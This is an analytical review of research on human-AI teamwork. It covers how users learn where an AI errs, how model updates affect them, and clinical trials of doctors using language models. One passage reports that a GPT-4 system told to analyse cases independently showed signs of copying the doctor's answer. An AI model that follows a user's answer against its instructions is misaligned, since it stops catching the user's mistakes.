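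The researchers tested stochasticity with four boundaries. Under three of them, Marvin was wrong only on objects that fitted the rule, and it erred on 100%, 85% or 70% of them. The share of workers making the best choice rose towards 100% over time, although workers found it harder to learn to trust Marvin when its errors were less regular. Under the fourth boundary, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15% of the others. With these two-sided errors, the share stayed close to 50%.

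### When is it worth accepting the advice?

If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting its answer earns an average of

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents.

Computing earns nothing, so accepting is better when *p* is above 16/20, or 80%. More generally, if a wrong acceptance costs *k* times as much as a right one earns, the break-even value of *p* is *k*/(1 + *k*).

A good mental model can raise a worker's earnings. Suppose Marvin is right on 80 of 100 objects and wrong on the other 20, which are all small circles. A worker who accepts every answer gains 320 cents and loses 320, so she earns nothing, as does a worker who never accepts. A worker who knows that Marvin is wrong on small circles accepts only the other 80 answers and earns 320 cents.

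The same formula raises a doubt about the result for two-sided errors. The table gives the average payment for accepting Marvin's answer under each of the four boundaries:

| Marvin's error rate on objects that fit the rule | Error rate on other objects | Payment for accepting, objects that fit | Payment for accepting, other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
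| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

When errors are two-sided, accepting good advice earns one cent on average instead of four. A worker who always computes gives up very little and avoids a 15% chance of losing 16 cents. She would also need to see about 200 objects to know that accepting is worthwhile, because the 15% error rate is so close to the 20% at which accepting stops paying that it takes that many to separate the two by two standard errors.

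Weak incentives may therefore explain part of the apparent failure to learn. They can't explain all of it if workers also kept accepting Marvin's answers on objects that fitted the rule, since that mistake cost as much as in the one-sided condition with the same 85% error rate. A fairer test would pay about 7.5 cents for each correct acceptance in the two-sided condition, to bring the average payment on the other objects back to four cents. If workers still did no better than chance, the scattered errors would be the likely cause.

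But the low incentive is also realistic. An AI with scattered errors is less useful when mistakes are expensive, even to someone who understands it perfectly. When 20 in every 100 objects fit the rule, the best possible score falls from 320 cents to 80.

### When a more accurate update makes the team worse

Users learn an error boundary from experience, so a change to the AI can make what they have learned wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem. They measure an update's compatibility by the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

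compatibility = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right.

Imagine that the worker in the last example has learned to override Marvin on small circles. The developers then release one of two updates, each of which halves the number of errors:

| | Old model | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 objects | 20 small circles | 10 small red circles | 10 large red squares |
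| AI's accuracy | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Compatibility | – | 100% | 87.5% |
| Score if the worker keeps her old rule | 320 cents | 320 cents | 120 cents |
| Score once she learns the new boundary | 320 cents | 360 cents | 360 cents |

After the incompatible update, she keeps accepting Marvin's answers on large red squares because they used to be right. Each of these mistakes costs 16 cents. If she takes 100 objects to notice and change her rule, she has lost 200 cents compared with the old model. After that she gains 40 cents for every 100 objects, so she needs another 500 objects to recover the loss. If the developers release another incompatible update before then, she may never recover it.

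The experiment used the same assembly-line platform. According to Bansal, compatible updates improved the teams' performance, while incompatible ones hurt it even though the AI had become more accurate. Workers whose mental models were wrong, or who were unsure when the AI failed, performed worst.

Ordinary retraining doesn't prevent the problem. On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard algorithms did not produce compatible updates. They therefore added a penalty for new errors to the quantity that training minimises:

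training loss = ordinary loss + μ × loss on cases that the old model got right.

If μ is 0, this is ordinary training. If μ is 1, an error on a case the old model got right counts twice as much as an error on one it got wrong. Raising μ makes the update more compatible but can make it less accurate. In general, the first gains in compatibility reduce accuracy relatively little, and later ones reduce it more.

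One weakness of the compatibility measure is that it counts every case the old model got right, even those where the user never trusted it and so won't be misled by new errors. It also doesn't account for whether the new errors follow a pattern. A user can learn to check large red squares, but she may never adapt to ten new errors with nothing in common.

One way to improve the measure is to give more weight to the cases each user sees. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the penalty in this way and reports that the best version improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average. The benefit varied widely, and some versions made the trade-off worse for some users. The "users" in one test were groups of records, such as wives and unmarried people, so that test didn't measure whether real people made better decisions.

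### How people judge a language model's abilities

Marvin's errors followed a rule that could be stated in a few words. Today's language models answer questions on almost any subject, and users have to guess from a few examples which other questions a model will answer well.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied these guesses with 203 online workers. Each worker answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities or mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The AI partners were language models that scored about as well as the human partners in each topic. Two-thirds of the workers saw the true scores after each estimate.

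Workers who didn't see the true scores thought the AI had beaten them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and another person by 0.8. Those who saw the scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. At the end, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person. The gap was about 0.2 points for less accurate partners.

The workers also expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the rest, even though they noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others. They believed this much more strongly of AIs than of people, although the true pattern was similar for both. With the less accurate AI, workers at first underestimated its scores in mathematics and video games. When they saw that it was weaker overall than they had thought, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including the two they had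 already underestimated. A user who reasons like this will tend to trust an AI too much where it is weak and too little where it is strong.

The language models in this experiment were weak by current standards. The best models of late 2026 would probably answer nearly all of these questions correctly, so high expectations on trivia would no longer be a mistake. People who assume that a model with one ability also has others may still misjudge it on harder tasks, where its performance is less even.

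Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a single answer. Participants first estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, literature and logical puzzles.

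For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's beliefs about the other, so the researchers focused on pairs that were more likely to have an effect. They then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their beliefs. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT ranked the two correctly about 81% of the time, so people's generalisations are fairly consistent. BERT also predicted that people would change their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

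But the generalisations were often wrong. When people saw that Llama-2, a model from 2023, had answered a question about saving and spending in economics, they became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong. It also tracked football players swapping positions in one question but failed on another with almost the same wording.

Vafa and colleagues show that a model can do better on every kind of question and still serve people worse. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. A user who sees that the first model can do only arithmetic asks it just the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. A user who assumes that the second model can do all mathematics asks it all 300 questions and gets 200 right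 answers and 100 wrong ones. With the payments from the assembly-line game, the first user earns 400 cents and the second loses 800.

To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched their answers. For each question, the score before scaling is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A higher α represents a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). An α of 4 would give the 80% break-even point of the assembly-line game. The researchers used BERT to estimate people's beliefs and scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1:

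| | User relies on the model above 50% | Above 90% | Above 95% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best for the least cautious users and worst for the most cautious. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people become overconfident in them.

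The figures support a weaker conclusion. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score mostly measures how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. GPT-4's score is only 0.013 below Alpaca's, so people would have been about one percentage point more confident in its wrong answers. With 500 sampled pairs of questions, that difference could be due to chance. The weighting also gives GPT-4 almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. The more important result may be that people had high expectations of all eight models, at roughly 60% confidence, on questions the models got wrong.

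All eight models are now old, and people have had more than two years to get used to better ones. Researchers still know little about which kinds of failure are easiest for users to learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies compared different patterns of AI errors.

Better models may also be harder to learn about because they fail less often. The worker in the assembly-line game needed to see about five of Marvin's mistakes to work out that it failed on small circles. If an AI is wrong on 2% of cases, a user has to go through about 250 cases to see five errors, and she will recognize them only if someone tells her the right answer each time. But she also has fewer errors to catch.

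### Teaching people where an AI fails

Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, name three things that can change a user's mental model: putting the data in context, making the AI's reasoning visible and giving feedback on performance. Their framework is conceptual, but an experiment by Kelly and colleagues provides some evidence on feedback. Workers without feedback rated the AI 2.2 points further above themselves than they rated a human partner. After 16 rounds of feedback, the remaining bias in favour of the AI was 0.2 to 0.6 points. Feedback removed most of the general overestimate, but workers still misjudged the AI's strengths and weaknesses in particular topics. The re-analysis by Berger and colleagues suggested that feedback may be more effective when the AI also explains its answers.

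Instead of waiting for users to meet the errors one by one, developers can look for patterns in advance and teach them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, describe the method in four stages:

1. Test the AI on questions with known answers, and separate those it gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. Use a program to find patterns among the errors and describe them in words, such as "linear equations in one variable".
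3. Turn each description into advice, such as "do not use the AI for linear equations in one variable", and let users practise on examples.
4. Test whether the training helped.

Mozannar and colleagues were the first to carry out all four stages, in 2023. Stringham and colleagues report that the training made people more accurate when an image-recognition model helped them classify pictures, but not when GPT-3.5 helped them answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large set of academic and professional test questions.

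To find out why, Stringham and colleagues first checked whether there were any patterns worth teaching. They used two measures. Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fit a pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it. They counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means that the AI was wrong at least one time in three. The patterns were existing labels on the questions, such as a subject or a school mathematics skill:

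| Model and questions | Patterns worth teaching | Share of errors covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | 1 | 11.2% |

Patterns did exist, but the stronger model had fewer. A user who perfectly learned GPT-4o's one pattern would still be unable to anticipate nearly 89% of its errors. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and there may be even less to teach users about newer models' errors on questions like these. Grouping the questions differently could reveal patterns that the existing labels miss.

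An error ratio of 0.5 is also a low threshold for telling someone not to use an AI. At that ratio, the user gives up two right answers for every wrong one she avoids, so the advice improves accuracy only if she gets more than two-thirds of those questions right herself. When wrong answers are very harmful, a lower ratio may be enough. In the assembly-line game, where the compute button was always right, players did better by overriding Marvin at any error ratio above 0.25.

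Stringham and colleagues compared four methods for finding error patterns automatically, using questions where they already knew the patterns. Asking a language model to describe what the errors had in common came close to recovering the patterns in some tests. The method Mozannar and colleagues had used, which groups similar questions together, did not come close. The participants in Mozannar's study may therefore have received poor descriptions of GPT-3.5's weaknesses, which could explain why the training did not help.

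In a user study by Stringham and colleagues, teaching people the model's failure patterns helped them predict whether it would get a question right but did not make their final answers more accurate.

Those two results are compatible, because a user can recognise that an AI is probably wrong without knowing the right answer. Suppose training helps her spot ten more of the AI's errors on questions with four options. If she can only guess among all four, she will get 2.5 of them right on average. If the training also makes her reject four correct answers, she will get three of those wrong on average, leaving her slightly worse off than before.

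## The user's expertise relative to the AI's

A user who recognises that the AI is wrong still has to find the right answer, so the team's performance also depends on her skill at the task. Research on expertise and AI advice covers the user's skill at the task (how often she is right without help), her experience with the AI (how much she has used this system or similar ones), and her judgement of her own skill (how well she knows how often she is right, and on which cases).

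A person can be skilled at a task, know whether the AI is better at it, or know when to overrule the AI, and can have one of these abilities without the others. Suppose a doctor is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the AI on 80. They disagree on 30 cases, and she is right on five of them. If she wrongly believes she is more accurate and keeps all her own answers, she gets 60 right. If she knows the AI is more accurate and always accepts its answer, she gets 80 right without learning any more medicine. To get 85, she must also know which five of her answers to keep when they disagree.

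### The blood-vessel experiment

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how skill at the task changes the value of advice. Their 58 participants already played Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help with Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in the brains of mice. For each video, the player decides whether the blood in a marked vessel is flowing or has stalled. The experiment had four stages, and half the videos in each showed a stall:

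1. Players judged 20 videos alone and saw the right answer after each one. This was practice, partly to break a habit, because the ordinary game shows four flowing vessels for every stalled one.
2. They judged 40 videos alone, without seeing the answers. This score was their baseline.
3. They judged 40 videos with an assistant's recommendation on the screen, and saw the right answer after each one.
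4. They judged 40 more with the assistant, without seeing the answers. This was the team's score.

The assistant was a simulation, so the researchers could fix its errors exactly. It was always wrong on 10 of 40 videos, but it came in three tunings, and each player worked with only one:

| Tuning | Stalls missed (of 20) | False alarms (of 20) | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
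| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 75% | 75% |
| Rarely misses stalls | 1 | 9 | 95% | 55% |
| Rarely raises false alarms | 9 | 1 | 55% | 95% |

On average, players went from 66% alone to 73% with the assistant, slightly below the assistant's own 75%. The researchers then used the second-stage scores to sort players into three groups:

| Skill | Players | Stage 1, alone | Stage 2, alone | Stage 3, with AI | Stage 4, with AI |
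|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 53% | 51% | 70% | 67% |
| Middle | 33 | 68% | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| High | 9 | 83% | 88% | 89% | 88% |

Low-skilled players, who barely beat chance on their own, gained the most. Fifteen of the 16 improved and none got worse. They still scored eight points below the assistant, though they could have matched it by accepting all its recommendations. In the middle group, 20 players improved, two stayed the same and 11 got worse.

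The groups also differed in how well they told good advice from bad. In the fourth stage, when the assistant was wrong, low-skilled players gave the right answer on 36% of videos, middle-skilled players on 60% and high-skilled players on 80%. When it was right, the figures were 77%, 77% and 91%. If the assistant's errors fell on videos of ordinary difficulty, high-skilled players working alone would have got about 88% right in both cases. Their unchanged average may therefore combine a small gain from good advice with a small loss from bad advice.

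The tuning made the most difference to the middle-skilled players. Their accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the assistant that rarely missed stalls, but only from 66% to 70% with the balanced assistant and from 68% to 72% with the one that rarely raised false alarms. Six of the eight middle-skilled players who had the assistant that rarely missed stalls ended up more accurate than it was.

Inkpen and colleagues attribute this to the players' own errors. Without help, players correctly identified 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. An assistant that rarely misses stalls does well on the stalled vessels that players often get wrong. Its mistakes are nearly all false alarms on flowing vessels, which players are good at recognising. Players of all skill levels gave the right answer on 68% of this assistant's errors, compared with 48% for the assistant that rarely raised false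 alarms.

Whichever assistant they had, most players did not notice how it was tuned and thought it made as many errors on flowing vessels as on stalled ones. If the tuning helped, it did so without giving them an accurate mental model of the AI. They may simply have seen for themselves when a vessel was flowing.

Another possible explanation is that the assistant that reported the most stalls helped partly by prompting players to rewatch the most videos. The game presents the task as finding stalls, and several players said they watched a video again when the assistant reported one. None described doing so when it reported a flowing vessel.

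### How much of the result could be chance?

A score based on only forty videos is imprecise. If a player's true accuracy is 70%, her score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/40), or about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 10 points. One player who stopped paying attention to the assistant fell from 60% to 55%, but that is a difference of two videos and is smaller than the standard error.

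The mixed results in the middle group are therefore less striking than they look. Even if the assistant had raised every middle-skilled player's true accuracy by exactly six points, roughly eight of the 33 would have scored lower with it by chance, compared with the 11 who actually did.

The tuning result is also uncertain. The eight players probably did improve, since the 95% confidence interval for their ten-point gain, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about 3 to 17 points. But the claim is that they improved more than players with the other tunings, who gained four points, and the interval for that six-point difference is roughly −2 to 14. Inkpen and colleagues report a significant effect of tuning in the middle group (*p* = 0.043), but their test compares players' average scores over the second and fourth stages, and in one of those stages nobody had an assistant. Among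 all 58 players, the three tunings did not differ significantly.

Sorting players by their baseline also introduces regression to the mean. Some players land in the low group because they had bad luck in the second stage. Their luck will probably be better in the fourth, so they will seem to improve even if the assistant has no effect. Players who reached the high group through good luck will seem to get worse.

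The first-stage scores can be used to check these gains, because the researchers didn't use them to form the groups. The low group scored 53% in that stage, which makes its gain about 14 points instead of 16. The middle group scored 68% both times. The high group scored 83%, so its gain would be five points instead of zero. But these scores come from only 20 practice videos each, and for nine players the standard error is nearly three points, so the high group's gain may not be real. The low group's large improvement is still clear when measured this way, but the finding that experts gain nothing is less certain.

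Players' ratings of themselves are also hard to interpret. After the fourth stage, players rated their own performance and the assistant's out of five. The 30 who had improved gave themselves an average of 2.87 and the assistant 3.43. The 11 who had got worse gave themselves 3.55 and the assistant 3.09. Overconfidence may have led some players to reject good advice. But weak players who knew they were weak had good reason to rate the assistant above themselves, and they also had the most to gain. The ratings therefore can't separate the effect of players' skill from the effect of knowing how skilled they were.

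### Do less experienced doctors benefit more?

A large study of skin lesions found a pattern similar to that in the blood-vessel experiment, but much weaker. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them qualified dermatologists. Participants chose among seven diagnoses for each image, first alone and then with help from a neural network. When the network showed a probability for each diagnosis, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

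The network alone scored 77.7% on its test images, averaged over the seven diagnoses, which is about what a typical participant scored with its help. Tschandl and colleagues state that good AI support gives better results than either doctors or AI alone. Their clearest evidence comes from pooling many people's answers with the network's probabilities, which gave 81.0%, against 76.9% for the network. This statistical pooling doesn't show that one doctor with advice would do better than the network.

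Less experienced participants gained more, but the correlation between experience and gain was only −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in gains. Confidence, which the researchers inferred from how quickly people answered, predicted gains better. The most experienced participants gained about 13 percentage points on cases where they seemed unsure, and nothing where they seemed confident. They were usually right when confident, which suggests they had a fair idea of their own skill.

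Participants at every level of experience did worse when given bad advice. In a follow-up with 155 participants, the researchers altered some of the network's output so that it favoured a random wrong diagnosis. The median change in accuracy was a gain of 9.5% with the real output and a loss of 6.3% with the altered output.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, found the same vulnerability in chest X-ray diagnosis. They gave eight cases with written advice to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who read X-rays less often. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy.

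Both groups did far worse with wrong advice. Among radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, compared with 42% of the other doctors. Gaube and colleagues call these doctors susceptible, but each doctor had only two chances to be misled. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of resisting bad advice on each case, 25% would fail both times and 25% would succeed both times, which is close to the actual 28% and 28%. These figures therefore don't show that some radiologists are much more gullible than others. The study also had no condition without advice, so we can't determine from it which group would gain more from a good AI.

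*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) most directly challenges the idea that weaker users gain more. It analyses the results of 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, in which AI advice produced no average gain. Radiologists gave a probability for each of 15 findings, and their error was the distance from the correct probability on a scale of 0 to 100. Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from increasing their error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4 points.

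Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI, either separately or together. Yu and colleagues also measured radiologists' skill on one set of patients and their gain from AI on another, a method called split sampling, and found no statistically significant relationship between the two. To show why the method matters, they repeated the analysis using the same cases for both measurements. Each extra point of error without AI then appeared to go with about 0.3 points more benefit, but most or all of that relationship came from regression to the mean.

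Inkpen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.59 between baseline accuracy and gain, but they did not split their data in this way, and the same second-stage score was used to calculate both. A score that is high by chance raises the baseline and lowers the gain, so some of that correlation would appear even if the assistant had no effect.

The studies measured expertise in different ways:

| Study | Skill at the task | Experience with AI | Judgement of own skill |
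|---|---|---|---|
| Inkpen and colleagues | Test without AI | Same practice for everyone | Self-rating |
| Tschandl and colleagues | Years of practice, with a screening test | – | Speed of answering |
| Gaube and colleagues | Specialty, years of practice | – | Confidence in each diagnosis |
| Yu and colleagues | Test without AI, specialty, years of practice | Earlier use of AI tools | – |

The findings probably disagree partly because the range of skill differed between studies. The Stall Catchers players ranged from chance to nearly 90%, and almost any sensible advice helps someone who is guessing. Yu and colleagues studied only radiologists, all with years of training. When people differ less in skill, luck accounts for more of the difference between their scores, and a real effect of skill is harder to find. Years of practice are an even weaker guide to skill, because two doctors with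 ten years of practice may differ greatly in accuracy.

The results also depended on the AI. The skin network was far more accurate than most participants, so they could gain a lot by following it, and beginners had the most room to improve. The X-ray AI was also better than most radiologists, but they misused its advice in ways that cancelled the benefit on average. Yu and colleagues found that the AI's accuracy on a given case predicted the effect of its advice better than anything they knew about the radiologist. Predictions within 20 points of the correct probability reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average. The few that were off by more than 80 points increased errors by 17 points.

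These studies are more consistent about who ends up most accurate. Radiologists who were better without AI were usually still better with it, and the three groups of Stall Catchers players kept the same ranking. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026), a meta-analysis, also found that junior clinicians with AI were less accurate than senior ones, after adjusting for the type of scan. A hospital can't assume that a tool will bring its weakest readers up to the level of its best, and it can't tell from their CVs who will benefit. Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist with and without the tool on a sample of realistic cases.

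### Doctors who work with a stronger language model

In the 2024 meta-analysis, human–AI teams tended to perform worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than the person. Language models are now often more accurate than the doctors who use them.

The best-known example is a trial from late 2023, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

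The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The estimated gain was 5 points for doctors who already used language models more than once a month and zero for those who used them less. But the interval for the frequent users ran from −7 to 16, so the trial can't show whether experience with the AI helped.

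The comparison with GPT-4 alone has several limitations. The model answered each of the six cases only three times, and its lead over doctors working without it could have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined their instructions to the model, whereas the doctors had to write their own. Because the score rewarded complete lists of evidence, some of the model's lead may reflect thorough writing under time pressure. Goh and colleagues suggest that training doctors to instruct the model might help them. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of the explanations for its result.

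Later trials changed how doctors and models worked together, and found larger gains:

| Trial | Model | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Collaborative GPT-4, doctor answers first | Custom GPT-4 | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% |
| Collaborative GPT-4, model answers first | Custom GPT-4 | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% |
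| Kidney disease | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The two middle rows come from *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), which used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues. The study tested 70 doctors with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. The system gave its own analysis of the case, compared it with the doctor's, and listed where the two agreed and disagreed. Doctors did better with this system than with ordinary references, whether they answered before or after seeing its analysis. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two orders.

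Neither group clearly differed from the model alone, which scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. But the model's score is based on 30 answers, so the lack of a clear difference doesn't show that the doctors performed as well as the model. When the doctor answered first, the model also showed signs of copying from her answer, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. Such copying would make it less likely to catch her mistakes.

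*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how doctors handle a stronger model's advice. In the trial, 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnosed complex written cases. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors in the AI group answered once, saw a suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise their answer.

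Doctors corrected 85 (48%) of the 178 answers that they got wrong at first and GPT-5 got right. Of the 69 answers they got right at first, they changed only one to a wrong answer after a wrong suggestion. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that recognising and using a correct suggestion may be a bigger obstacle than the model's accuracy.

Before they saw the AI's suggestions, doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time, well below the 37.2% of the group that never had AI. They may have made less effort because they knew help was coming, or the groups may have differed by chance. The difference of about 20 points between the two groups is therefore a safer estimate of the gain from AI than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

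Experience did not significantly change the benefit in this trial, although the researchers warn that it was too small to rule out a difference. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) reports a similar result. After reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 27 mid-career doctors improved from 42% to 69%, and 15 senior doctors improved from 59% to 83%. The doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases twice, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt.

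Beginners can gain even more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports that 68 students in a trial chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time with a language model and 32.4% without one. Training in using AI may help too. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model, compared with 42.6% for those without one. Because the doctors received both the course and the model, these figures don't show how much the course contributed.

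### Can a weaker user only subtract?

If an AI is much more accurate than its user, one could argue that she should have no say because she can only make things worse. When she agrees with the AI, she changes nothing. When she disagrees, the AI is usually right, so overruling it usually replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In the earlier example, the doctor was right on five of her 30 disagreements with the AI, so overruling it in a typical disagreement makes the answer worse five times out of six. By this argument, the best she can do is accept every answer, and the hospital could save her time by leaving her out.

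Some of the evidence fits this well. Low-skilled Stall Catchers players would have scored eight points higher if they had copied the assistant, and the doctors in the kidney trial finished 20 points below GPT-5. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than GPT-5 and would probably have widened the gap in the kidney trial.

However, the argument assumes that the user can't tell when she is right to disagree with the AI. The middle-skilled Stall Catchers players were less accurate than their assistant, but those whose assistant rarely missed stalls could recognize flowing vessels and outperformed it by about five points. This group had only eight people, but it shows that a less accurate user can still know when to overrule the AI. The doctor in the example needs to find the five cases where she is right and accept the AI's answer in the other 25.

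Users who are weaker than the AI can still improve the team's performance, but in chess this advantage may not last. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament that allowed players to team up with chess programs, beating teams that included grandmasters. The programs already played far better than the two amateurs, who contributed by knowing when to consult which program and how to compare the programs' suggestions. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited their method of working with the machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs, nearly every game is now a draw.

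A second reply is that teams may perform poorly because of how doctors and AI are set up to work together. The same version of the skin network raised accuracy by 13 points when it showed a probability for each diagnosis, but not when it showed only the probability of cancer or a set of similar images. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) also found that the format of a model's advice had a large effect on doctors' accuracy. Neither the model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses made them significantly more accurate than doctors without advice. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the X-ray analysis, has proposed showing advice only when the doctor is unsure. The AI would read the cases on which it was confident, and doctors would handle the rest.

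Better arrangements have so far raised doctors' scores closer to the model's, but not clearly above it. This is good evidence that advice can help doctors, but weaker evidence against the claim that the model would do better without them.

The most important reply is that "AI alone" still depended on clinicians in these trials. They had collected the relevant history, examination findings and test results, and decided which to include in the written case given to the model. A doctor may therefore be essential to preparing a case even if they add nothing once it is written up. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without a doctor, because their trial did not test interviewing patients or gathering data. Bentegeac and colleagues give a similar warning.

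Only a trial with real patients can test this, and the largest one here had no AI-only group. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) included 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior doctor to consult. A random half of the officers had a language model that checked their notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes.

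Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimate slightly favoured the AI, but the difference was not significant. But reviewers found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes. They also examined 1,000 of the most serious warnings and judged about 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573, and the reviewers considered 72% of the officers' responses unjustified.

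The model had only the information these officers typed in after talking to the patient and examining them. The trial therefore can't show how well the model would have done without the officers, although the results make the officers look like users who worsen the performance of a better adviser.

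## Choosing and training a model to fit its user

If users correct some of an AI's errors more easily than others, a developer can try to give them a model that makes the errors they correct more easily. The simplest way is to tune the model.

In a hypothetical example with 40 cases, 20 of them positive, three models each get ten cases wrong. The user corrects 60% of the false alarms and 20% of the misses. She resembles the middle-skilled Stall Catchers players, who did best with the assistant that rarely missed a stall.

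| | 9 false alarms, 1 miss | 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 1 false alarm, 9 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Errors the user corrects | 5.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Team's accuracy if she never rejects right advice | 89% | 85% | 81% |
| Team's accuracy if she rejects 10% of right advice | 81.5% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Share of right advice she can reject before the gain is gone | 18.7% | 13.3% | 8.0% |

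With the model in the first column, she corrects 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.6 errors, which leaves 4.4. But each model also gives correct advice on 30 cases, and if she rejects 10% of it, she loses three correct answers. With the model whose errors are mostly misses, she loses more correct answers than she corrects errors, so the team does worse than the model alone.

Rejecting all right advice at the same rate lowers the three scores equally, so the best model stays the same. The order can change if she distrusts alarms in particular. Let *a* be the share of right alarms that she rejects and *b* the share of right all-clears that she rejects. Replacing one miss with one false alarm changes the team's expected number of right answers by

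(0.6 − *a*) − (0.2 − *b*).

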